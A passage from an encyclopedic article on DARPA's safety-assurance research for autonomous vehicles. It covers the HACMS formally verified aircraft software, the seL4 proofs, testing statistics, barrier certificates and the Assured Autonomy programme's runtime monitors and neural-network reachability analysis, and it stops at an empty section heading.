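# Defence research on assured autonomy and the public funding of AI safety

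## Safety assurance and why machine learning made it harder

Assured autonomy is a field of engineering research that seeks well-founded confidence in machines that act without a human operator, such as drones and driverless cars. From the 2010s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a prominent funder in the United States, paid engineers to make such machines demonstrably safe with control theory, mathematical proof and monitors that watch the machine as it runs. AI safety is a wider field that deals with harm from AI systems of every kind, including chatbots. When civilian governments began to fund AI safety research, they had to choose between control engineers and logicians, people who study the inner workings of trained models, and researchers from other disciplines. Whether the defence agencies' approach to autonomous machines shaped that choice depends on how DARPA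 picks its disciplines, and on what those disciplines can and cannot do once a machine learns from data.

### How DARPA works

The US Department of Defense, now the Department of War, created DARPA in 1958, partly in reaction to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency had a budget of $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021 and about 100 programme managers to spend it. It runs no laboratories, and in fiscal 2020 companies did 62% of its research by value and universities 18%.

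A DARPA programme depends heavily on its manager. According to *What is a Program Manager?*, DARPA appoints managers for two years and can extend the appointment to four. They conceive a programme, set its technical milestones and oversee the teams. Before a programme starts, its manager has to answer eight standard questions, known as the Heilmeier Catechism, which DARPA describes in *Structured for innovation* as the test of whether a risk is worth taking. The manager then drafts the call, the public document in which a funder says what research it will pay for. Under DARPA's (2023) guide to such calls, the manager also leads the review, reads every proposal unless a conflict of interest prevents it, and recommends which to fund. Other reviewers contribute evaluations, but the manager also applies "independent judgment". The director of the technical office usually checks the recommendations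 against the agency's needs.

Funding typically lasts three to five years, and a manager can stop a project that misses its milestones. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the National Science Foundation, the main US civilian funder of basic research in many fields. Programme managers there generally inherit existing programmes and choose projects mainly by peer-review panels' rankings.

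At DARPA, one programme manager's view of a problem can decide which disciplines get funded. A manager who thinks safety is a matter of proof writes a call for proofs, and the researchers who can supply them apply. But managers leave and programmes close, and some critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service think this turnover makes DARPA lose institutional memory. What people learned from a programme then has to survive in papers, software and the later careers of those who worked on it.

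### What engineers mean by assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will meet its safety requirements. To know whether it meets them, engineers need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A vehicle's specification could include "never let the gap to the vehicle ahead fall below two metres while moving", but "drive carefully" would be too vague.

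An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. A claim that a car is safe to sell might rest on smaller claims about its brakes, sensors and software, each supported by test results or engineering records. The format is useful because a critic can challenge a particular link in the argument.

DARPA's work in this area concerns cyber-physical systems, such as aircraft or power grids, in which software controls physical processes. The basic design is a loop in which sensors measure what is happening, a controller computes a response, and actuators such as brakes or rudders carry it out. A learning-enabled component is a part of such a system that gets its behaviour from training on data.

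*Assured Autonomy*, a 2017 briefing by Sandeep Neema for prospective applicants to the DARPA programme of that name, which Neema managed, illustrates the difference such a component makes with two braking systems. In the first, a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal and electronics apply the brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for this system. In the second, the car brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained neural network that interprets the picture, and a controller that learns how the car responds. Neema judged that engineers in 2017 could not provide assurance for the second system, although the brakes might be the same.

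### Proof and the barrier certificate

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification. Engineers write the model and the specification in a precise notation, then use software to check a proof or to search every possible behaviour of the model for violations. A proof therefore covers every run that the model allows, whereas a test examines only one. The method can handle a system as large as the operating-system kernel that DARPA's HACMS programme put on a drone. Better proof tools do not remove one limit, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, but the product itself operates in the real world.

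In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a system as it operates, so engineers do not need to prove its main controller safe in advance. If the system comes too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a trusted backup.

Both methods draw on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system where one wants it. One of its tools, the barrier certificate, shows how a proof about a moving machine can work at all. The obvious way to prove that a machine never reaches an unsafe state is to calculate every state it could reach, and for complicated machines that calculation is very hard. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, avoided it. Write x for the state of the system, meaning all the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. Then look for a function B that gives each state a single number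 and meets these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in which the system can start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever disturbance acts on it within the limits assumed.

If such a function exists, the system is safe. B is positive in every unsafe state, but it starts at or below 0 and never rises, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

A braking car is a simple example. Let v be its speed and s the gap to an obstacle, and assume that the brakes always slow the car by at least a metres per second each second. Let B = v²/(2a) − s, which is the longest possible stopping distance minus the gap. B is at or below 0 if the car starts braking with enough room, and positive if the car has gone through the obstacle. While the car brakes, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap, so B never increases, and so it cannot become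 positive if it starts at or below 0. With a = 5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the longest stopping distance is 40 metres. If the car starts to brake 50 metres away, B starts at −10, which proves without any test drives that the car cannot hit the obstacle, however the braking force varies above its minimum.

On ice, the same car can slow by only 3 metres per second each second, so it needs about 67 metres to stop, and it crashes. The algebra is correct, but it relies on a false assumption about the brakes. Littlewood and Strigini described this gap, and it explains why so much later work concerns the world model, the mathematical description of the environment in which a system acts.

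A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and is easier to check than to find, though Prajna and Jadbabaie concede that constructing a barrier certificate is generally not easy and that even checking one can be hard. Their practical method, for systems that polynomials can describe, takes a polynomial B with unknown coefficients and requires certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can never be negative. A standard optimisation procedure then searches for coefficients that work. They also give a looser version of the third condition, in which the ban on B increasing applies only at the boundary, where B = 0. More functions satisfy this version, but the search loses convexity, the mathematical property that made it reliable.

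*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) notes that failing to find a certificate reveals little about whether a system is safe. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) treats the existence of a certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety in systems that move in discrete time steps, so every safe system of that kind has one. But that certificate may not be a polynomial or any other kind of function that the search would try.

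Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extended barrier certificates to systems with random behaviour, where the certificate proves an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Barrier certificates are also used for runtime assurance. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, the function marks out the states from which a backup controller can still recover. The test cases are a water-tank pump and a car that obeys stop signs.

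### Why testing alone is not enough

Engineers can check that a machine meets a modest safety target by running it for long enough. They need this mathematics for demanding targets, because the tests would take too long to be practical.

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication, as a reminder that seeing no complications does not mean there is no risk.

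To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a team needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. Neema put the usual number of physical trials in 2017 at 10,000 to 100,000. If none failed, 10,000 trials would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, and 100,000 trials a bound of about 3 in 100,000.

Civil aviation requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for critical systems on airliners. They note that this still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that failure rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a thousand.

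Changing the statistical method does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which begins from what the observer believed beforehand. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees software run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another t hours. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and they thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

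Road vehicles face the same problem, measured in miles. Neema's briefing cited a figure of 11 billion miles of driving from a 2016 RAND Corporation report, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but when DARPA launched the programme, it said that simulation offered "very little confidence", especially for rare events with grave consequences (DARPA, 2017).

Learning makes it harder to establish safety by counting failure-free trials. The 3/n rule assumes that the system tested is the one people will use, and that they will use it in similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a bug fix can introduce a new and worse fault, and that only another long run without failures restores confidence. A system that keeps learning after delivery is in effect constantly receiving fixes that nobody inspects individually. Strictly, the count of failure-free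 trials restarts at zero with each update.

Proof does not automatically provide the assurance that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini also examined how combining different kinds of evidence, such as a long test without failures and a developer's good record, affects confidence, and found that it rises, but not dramatically. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no proof had yet done so. An assurance case can present proofs and test results together, but the format does not make up for weaknesses in the evidence.

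### Certification rules and trained networks

Regulators had long known that testing could not demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so aviation controlled how software was developed. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, link those to the code that implements them, and link the code to tests. An inspector can then trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, and any line of code back to its purpose.

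A trained network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. An inspector cannot trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway" to particular weights. Often the requirement itself is hard to write down. Engineers turned to learning because nobody can state, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like. Part of the specification is therefore implicit in the training data, and it may be wrong.

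A neural network's accuracy on held-back examples is poor evidence that it is safe. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that relying on such scores means assuming that future data will resemble past data, which is a bad assumption for a military vehicle in contested territory. Small changes to the input, whether from sensor noise or a deliberate attack, can also cause a trained model to make errors. Formal methods are hard to scale because the number of possible situations grows so fast.

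The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly concluded in a research plan that tracing low-level requirements and repeating tests are not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies. In a briefing, the FAA (2024) accepted that it would have to modify its software assurance process for systems that adapt or whose workings nobody can inspect.

People disagree about how much of the old structure to keep. Neema wanted goal-oriented assurance, in which the developer states safety goals and produces evidence that the system meets them, instead of showing that the team followed a prescribed process. The FAA, in its roadmap for AI safety assurance, prefers to bring AI into aviation under existing safety requirements. These positions are closer than they sound, because the regulator can still require that failures be very rare while accepting a new kind of evidence that a system meets that requirement,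 though what that evidence should be is unsolved.

Writing new rules has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, formed a joint committee on the subject in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) analysed the gaps in existing standards. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for guidelines meant to fill those gaps, while EUROCAE has also listed the end of December 2026. DARPA had announced its own research programme on the problem in August 2017.

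### What would show that one funder influenced another

Two funders can support the same discipline without either having influenced the other. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania introduced the barrier certificate thirteen years before DARPA launched Assured Autonomy. Researchers at NASA and in London and Pisa made the case against relying on tests in the early 1990s. Any official could have read those papers, so showing that one funder influenced another requires evidence that this shared reading would not explain equally well.

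A document that cites a predecessor is the most direct evidence of influence, but its weight depends on how specific the citation is. DARPA's 2017 launch statement mentions building on "recent breakthroughs in autonomous cyber systems and formal methods" and cites a 2016 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon. This shows that DARPA knew the report and found it useful to cite. It doesn't show that the programme would have been different without the report, since officials also cite earlier work to justify what they already want to do. A civilian funding call would be much stronger evidence if it named a defence programme, adopted one of its methods and gave that programme's results as the reason.

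When the same people appear in defence research and publicly funded AI safety, their role determines whether this is stronger evidence than a citation that ideas moved between the two, or almost no evidence. A DARPA programme manager drafts the call for proposals and recommends the winners, so someone who moved from a defence programme to a similar job elsewhere could bring a whole conception of the problem with them. A professor with grants from both kinds of funder is much weaker evidence, because few people can verify a neural network and any funder who wanted that done would end up paying some of the same ones. The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that DARPA's managers find their successors within the same network of researchers, so the same names will recur even where no idea has moved.

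Shared terms are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because whole disciplines use the same technical words. The phrase "formal verification" in a call is evidence of almost nothing. "Continual assurance", which DARPA promised from its programme, is rarer. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, defines it as assurance that engineers give provisionally at the design stage and then keep re-evaluating as the system and its surroundings change. If a later civilian call used the phrase with the same meaning, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

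A funder can copy how DARPA organises research without working in the same field. The US government modelled two other agencies on DARPA, IARPA for intelligence and ARPA-E for energy, and each applied the approach to its own subject. A civilian funder with powerful programme managers and short programmes may likewise have learned from DARPA how to run research but got its ideas about AI safety elsewhere.

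## HACMS: formally verified software on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) applied formal verification to software on real aircraft. It ran from August 2012 to April 2017 and aimed to produce vehicle software without the bugs that let hackers take control. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, founded the programme. Its three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017).

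In 2011 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching the car. One of their four methods was a song that played normally on a computer but caused a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into memory than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker run their own code.

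HACMS dealt only with implementation errors of this sort. Its managers assumed that the hardware works correctly and that the attacker works remotely and knows everything about the system, including its source code. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), written by engineers who worked on the aircraft, adds two more restrictions. The engineers could not guarantee that commands would get through radio jamming, and they treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. HACMS therefore tried to stop outsiders from taking over a vehicle, which is only part of making it safe.

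Two existing pieces of software, CompCert and seL4, persuaded DARPA that the programme had a chance of succeeding. CompCert is a compiler proven to produce machine code that behaves as the source program requires, and seL4 is an operating-system kernel from Australia.

### Teams and vehicles

The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the Air Team, which also included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian group that had built seL4. That group's project page, Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, gives the Air Team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years and describes its members as working on formal verification and on synthesis, the automatic generation of code from specifications. A Ground Team worked on a robot and a military truck. Draper Laboratory, the security company AIS and Oxford University formed the Red Team, whose job was to break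 in.

The Air Team had two aircraft. The first was a hobby quadcopter that any researcher in the programme could work on. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. Only people connected with Boeing had access to it. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

### What the Air Team verified

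The work started with an architecture model that listed the software components and every connection between them. Each component had a contract stating what it assumed about its inputs and what it guaranteed if those assumptions held. A tool called AGREE then tried to prove that the component contracts together implied the contract for the whole system, and produced a counterexample if the proof failed. Engineers still had to show, by proof or testing, that each component met its own contract.

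Another tool, Resolute, built assurance cases from the same model. The claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station required evidence that the encryption was correct and that every command passed through the decryption component before anything acted on it. Resolute checked the second point by tracing connections in the model, and repeated the check whenever the design changed.

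Galois designed a programming language, Ivory, for writing the components. Ivory generates C code, the usual language for such machines, but forbids many of the operations that make C dangerous. For example, arrays have a fixed length, and programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. An Ivory program therefore cannot contain a buffer overflow. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, say that Ivory alone gives assurance against crashes but not high assurance that a program does its job correctly.

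The architecture also separated critical software from everything else. The helicopter's original mission computer, which handled communications and the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ as one program, so an attacker who got into any part could reach the rest. Boeing's engineers first moved the whole program, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the software into isolated partitions and rewrite the critical ones. They left the camera software unchanged on ordinary Linux, which everyone expected to have flaws. The managers compared this approach to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

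### What the seL4 proof guarantees

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted control of the machine, so a bug in it can undermine every program that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need such control. It is written in about 10,000 lines of C.

seL4's central theorem is functional correctness, meaning that the C code can do only what the kernel's formal specification allows. The machine-checked proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common kinds of bug. Further theorems concern isolation. A program on seL4 can affect another only if it holds a capability, a token that refers to an object and lists what the holder may do with it. The seL4 team proved that no component can gain more authority than the access policy gives it or modify data without the policy's permission. With a suitable configuration, a component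 also cannot read another's data without permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these theorems. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, although the proof does not cover them. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, where the time a program takes to do something can reveal a secret.

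CompCert shows that such assumptions can fail. When the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs, he found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors in the part that Xavier Leroy, CompCert's developer, had proved correct.

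The theorems also depend on how engineers configure the kernel. Klein and colleagues reported in 2018 that the full set of proofs covered one family of ARM processors, but that only the functional correctness proof applied when the kernel used the processor's support for virtual machines. seL4's *Verified Configurations* still lists only functional correctness for that mode on the same processors. The quadcopter ran its camera software in a virtual machine on an ARM chip, so the isolation theorems probably did not strictly cover the system the Red Team attacked. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unverified, and the helicopter's flight computer used a commercial operating system without a proof.

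### The attacks

The Red Team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, their source code and their documentation. The team made the quadcopter ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took over the aircraft in flight. It broke into the helicopter's software within an hour.

For Phase 1, the Air Team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that the new version was memory-safe, would discard malformed or unauthenticated messages, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The Red Team again had the source code and six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

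In Phase 2, the quadcopter had a second computer running seL4, as the helicopter did, and the Red Team started with administrator rights inside the Linux partition that held the camera software. After six weeks, the team had not escaped from that partition on either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying, and destroyed the camera application without affecting the flight. Fisher told Big Think that on the helicopter the attackers could only crash their own partition, which the system then restarted.

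In Phase 3 the Air Team added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the rest of the software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. In February 2017 the helicopter flew from a Boeing site in Arizona while infected with a virus from a compromised USB device and with malicious camera software that tried to change the route. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not endanger the flight.

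Later summaries make this record sound cleaner than it was. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, says that nobody has yet hacked the system. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says that the team found numerous vulnerabilities during the programme, and that the developers removed many of them between phases but some remained at the end. Cofer and colleagues say that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerability in the parts of the two aircraft that they had re-engineered. These accounts are compatible, because Draper's report also covers the ground vehicles and some of the flaws fell outside the programme's scope. The record supports only the claim that skilled attackers with inside knowledge failed, in several six-week attempts, to get past the rebuilt parts of two aircraft. These tests were unusually demanding, but they cannot rule out vulnerabilities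 that the attackers missed.

### Whether the helicopter had a crew

Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) describes the target of the 2015 attack as an unmanned helicopter, and *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) also describes the helicopter in the final demonstrations as unmanned. DARPA's case study, however, reports that two test pilots were at the controls during an in-flight attack and that the team was willing to risk their lives.

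The helicopter can fly unmanned, but it has room for two pilots. Cofer and colleagues say that on test flights it carried a safety pilot who could override the autonomous system. According to Klein and colleagues, US aviation rules required the safety pilot on the February 2017 flight, but the pilot never touched the controls. The engineers mention only one person aboard, so it is unclear whether there was a second.

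### The cost of proof

Fisher and colleagues estimate that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and eleven more to prove correct, plus nine for research on the proof tools. They give the length of the proof as 480,000 lines, but that includes later work. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* records 200,000 lines when the team first completed the proof in 2009, covering 7,500 lines of C. Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, says in the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that people wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and software generated the rest. On these figures, a person-year of proof work covered about 700 lines of C.

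The effort required also rose faster than the size of the task. In *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014), Staples, Jeffery and colleagues found that effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. Together, these results imply that doubling the length of a specification roughly quadruples the work.

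Heiser uses a program that sorts a list to explain why the specification matters more than the code. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 satisfies it for any list of three numbers. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The sorting code has not changed, but there is much more to prove. In an operating system, a property may depend on many pieces of stored data, and the proof has to cover every piece of code that could alter them.

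The square law is at best a rough guide. Matichuk and colleagues studied individual lemmas, and Heiser had only a few whole systems to compare. seL4's specification is almost three times as long as that of SeKVM, another verified system, and its proof is about seven times as long, which is close to a square law. But a third system, CertiKOS, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof four times as long.

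Dividing a system into parts can reduce the work of verifying it. If the work grows with the square of the specification's length S, then k equal parts take k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so ten parts need a tenth of the work, plus the effort of proving that they fit together. A compiler is easy to divide into separate passes. CompCert has more than ten, and its code and proof together took three person-years. In a microkernel, almost everything depends on everything else, so the seL4 team had to prove properties of the whole kernel at once.

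HACMS kept costs down by verifying only some of its software. A verified kernel could isolate the rest, so the team did not have to prove it correct. Formal-methods experts were also scarce, with a 2006 estimate putting their number worldwide below 5,000.

### After HACMS

In the last phase, researchers studied how to use the methods in satellites, ground robots and networked weapons. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, also credits the programme with prompting a clause in a US defence authorisation act that named HACMS tools and told the Pentagon to study them. This is direct evidence of influence, but only within defence. Andrew Appel of Princeton worked on HACMS and then led DeepSpec, a civilian verification project with $10 million from the National Science Foundation. This is weaker evidence, because Appel was already a leading figure in the field. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme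 later used HACMS as a precedent.

That precedent is limited because HACMS verified ordinary code against written specifications, and none of the verified components had learned its behaviour from data. Isolation can contain a learned component if the aircraft can fly without it, as it could without the camera. A geofence could also restrain a learned controller, because the boundary of a permitted area is easy to specify. But Klein and colleagues warn that their approach yields less when safety depends on large trusted components. A neural network that steers an aircraft is one of these. Even if engineers protected it from every hacker, it could still mistake a hillside for open sky. Nobody can specify in pixels what counts as a hillside, and the same is true of a pedestrian. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme took on this kind of problem next.

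## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme: what it asked for and what it built

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, its programme for vehicles that depend on learned components, on 16 August 2017. It issued the call for proposals the same month, with a deadline of 19 October, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). DARPA planned an 18-month phase to build the first tools and two 15-month phases to scale them up and demonstrate them on vehicles. It wanted the finished tools to be public, for commercial as well as military use.

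Sandeep Neema conceived and managed the programme. According to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, he worked at the agency from July 2016 to September 2022, well beyond the usual four-year limit, though the Pentagon's test office named William Martin as project lead in May 2022. Neema became a professor of computer science at Vanderbilt University in August 2020, while still at DARPA. Vanderbilt had been one of the programme's research teams since the first phase, so the appointment came after the award, but the overlap shows how small this research community was.

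### The four technical areas

Neema's briefing for applicants divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools for designing and verifying systems with learned components. They included formal verification, simulators that try to provoke unexpected behaviour, and software that generates monitors automatically.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered learning algorithms that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect when conditions have drifted away from the training data.
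- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases in a form that software can re-evaluate while the vehicle operates.
- Integration and experimentation covered the vehicles and the test problems.

An organisation that supplied a vehicle could not also receive money to build tools, so nobody set the problems for their own tools. The briefing's example was an autonomous ship that would first learn to recognise other vessels and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and later to trail a vessel that was trying to get away.

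Neema also gave example targets and asked applicants to propose similar measures of their own. In the table, a dimension is one of the numbers that describe the system's state, such as a speed or an angle. Conditional evidence is evidence that holds only while certain conditions are met.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system the tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
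| Extra computing load from monitors | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The last row sets the most ambitious target. A thousandth of the usual number of trials is between 10 and 100. Even after 100 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 3%. Nearly all the confidence in a vehicle that met this target would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

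These areas suited researchers in formal methods, control theory and software safety. None of them called for interpretability research, the study of how a trained model produces its outputs. DARPA funded work closer to interpretability in a separate programme, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which aimed at systems that could explain their conclusions to users. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows that the two programmes had similar budgets. Assured Autonomy had $15.7 million in fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020. The corresponding figures for Explainable Artificial Intelligence were $17.4 million, $18.8 million and $26.1 million. DARPA therefore funded both proof and explanation, but treated them as separate problems for separate groups of researchers.

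### The research teams

Neema had expected to fund two test vehicles, but the programme had three by the end of the first phase. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the three vehicles and the teams that worked on them.

Boeing supplied an aircraft and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, the contractor SGT, and Collins Aerospace, the successor to the company that had led HACMS's Air Team. They tested their methods on a small aircraft taxiing on an airfield. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center supplied a light off-road vehicle, and HRL Laboratories of Malibu, California, built the tools for it. Northrop Grumman worked on an autonomous underwater vehicle with the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt's group came from its Institute for Software Integrated Systems, which studies the engineering of software-controlled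 machines. Gabor Karsai led the group, with Xenofon Koutsoukos in charge of the monitors and Taylor Johnson in charge of verification.

HigherGov's procurement record *FA875018C0092* shows that DARPA received 34 offers and that HRL won a contract worth just under $10 million in May 2018. The contract later grew to $12.6 million, and its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024.

HRL was one of these teams. Its tools calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use, and its researchers reproduced those failures in simulation. They then gave the vehicle a learned component that sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and not-ground, so that the vehicle could find obstacles. They had proved some mathematical properties of this component, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the model they had used. DARPA reported that the system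 performed significantly better than a baseline, but gave no figures. Its account of the first phase also gives no results for any of the measures in Neema's table.

### Continual assurance

Older safety standards assume that a system stops changing once it is in use. DARPA considered that assumption unworkable for machines that learn, so it proposed continual assurance, in which software keeps checking and updating the engineers' provisional safety case while the system operates.

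Conditional evidence makes this possible. The braking proof in the first section, for example, depends on how well the brakes grip. In a conventional safety case, engineers write that assumption down and hope it stays true. Under continual assurance, a monitor measures the deceleration. If it is lower than the proof assumes, the proof no longer supports the claim that the car can stop in time, and the car has to slow down or hand over control.

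The same scheme can cover a learned component. Engineers may be able to show that a car is safe as long as its camera network estimates distances to within half a metre. They cannot prove that the network always does so, but they can test it on pictures like those it trained on and have a monitor check that new pictures resemble the training pictures. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), a public catalogue of the programme's results, describes design-time analysis as establishing how the system behaves and runtime tools as keeping it close to the analysed behaviour.

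The monitor still has to detect the problem in time, but it may detect an icy road only when the car brakes. The vehicle also needs something safe to do when its safety case fails, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop as a car usually can.

### How to verify a network that controls a vehicle

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. The method, as described by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, alternates between the network and the vehicle:

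1. Choose the set of states in which the vehicle might start.
2. Push that set through the network to get every command the network could give.
3. Push the states and commands through the equations of motion to get every state the vehicle could reach by the next command.
4. Check whether any of those states is unsafe. If none is, go back to step 2 with the new set.

A small example shows the arithmetic. A cart is heading for a wall. The gap s is between 5 and 7 metres and the speed v is between 2 and 4 metres per second. The network has two inputs, s and v, and a single ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common building block of such networks, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its output is the braking, a = max(0, 2v − s), which the cart applies for one second. By the end of that second

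v′ = v − a and s′ = s − v + a/2.

A gap of less than 2 metres is unsafe.

The crude approach treats each quantity as a separate range, so it can combine values that never occur together. Since 2v − s lies between −3 and 3, a lies between 0 and 3. The smallest possible gap then seems to be 5 − 4 + 0 = 1 metre, which is unsafe. That figure assumes no braking at the shortest gap and highest speed, but the network brakes at 3 when the gap is 5 metres and the speed is 4 metres per second.

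A better calculation splits the starting set in two, according to whether the ReLU is on or off:

- Where 2v ≥ s, the unit is on and a = 2v − s. Substituting this gives s′ = s/2, which is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres.
- Where 2v < s, the unit is off and a = 0, so s′ = s − v. Since v is less than s/2, this gap is more than s/2, and so again more than 2.5 metres.

In both cases the cart is still rolling forward when the one-second period ends, so the gap is smallest then. The gap is never less than 2.5 metres, which proves that the cart is safe for one second from all the infinitely many starting states.

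A cart that started 5 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second is now 2.5 metres away, moving at 1 metre per second. Here 2v − s = −0.5, so the network does not brake during the next second, and the cart rolls to 1.5 metres from the wall. The analysis has found a real fault in the controller and a starting state that triggers it.

Software for larger networks usually calculates a set that is somewhat too big, called an overapproximation. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the engineers can't tell whether the system is unsafe or the result is a false alarm like the 1-metre gap. Vanderbilt's verification tool, NNV, reduces false alarms by using star sets, a way of describing sets that tracks how the variables depend on each other. Karsai and colleagues compared several descriptions on a benchmark from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system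 for aircraft, and star sets gave the smallest overapproximation.

Computing the exact set can take a lot of computation, because each ReLU that could be either on or off can split the set in two. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ pieces, so thirty units could produce more than a billion. Approximate methods avoid the splitting by using a larger set, which leads to more false alarms.

### The tools and a benchmark

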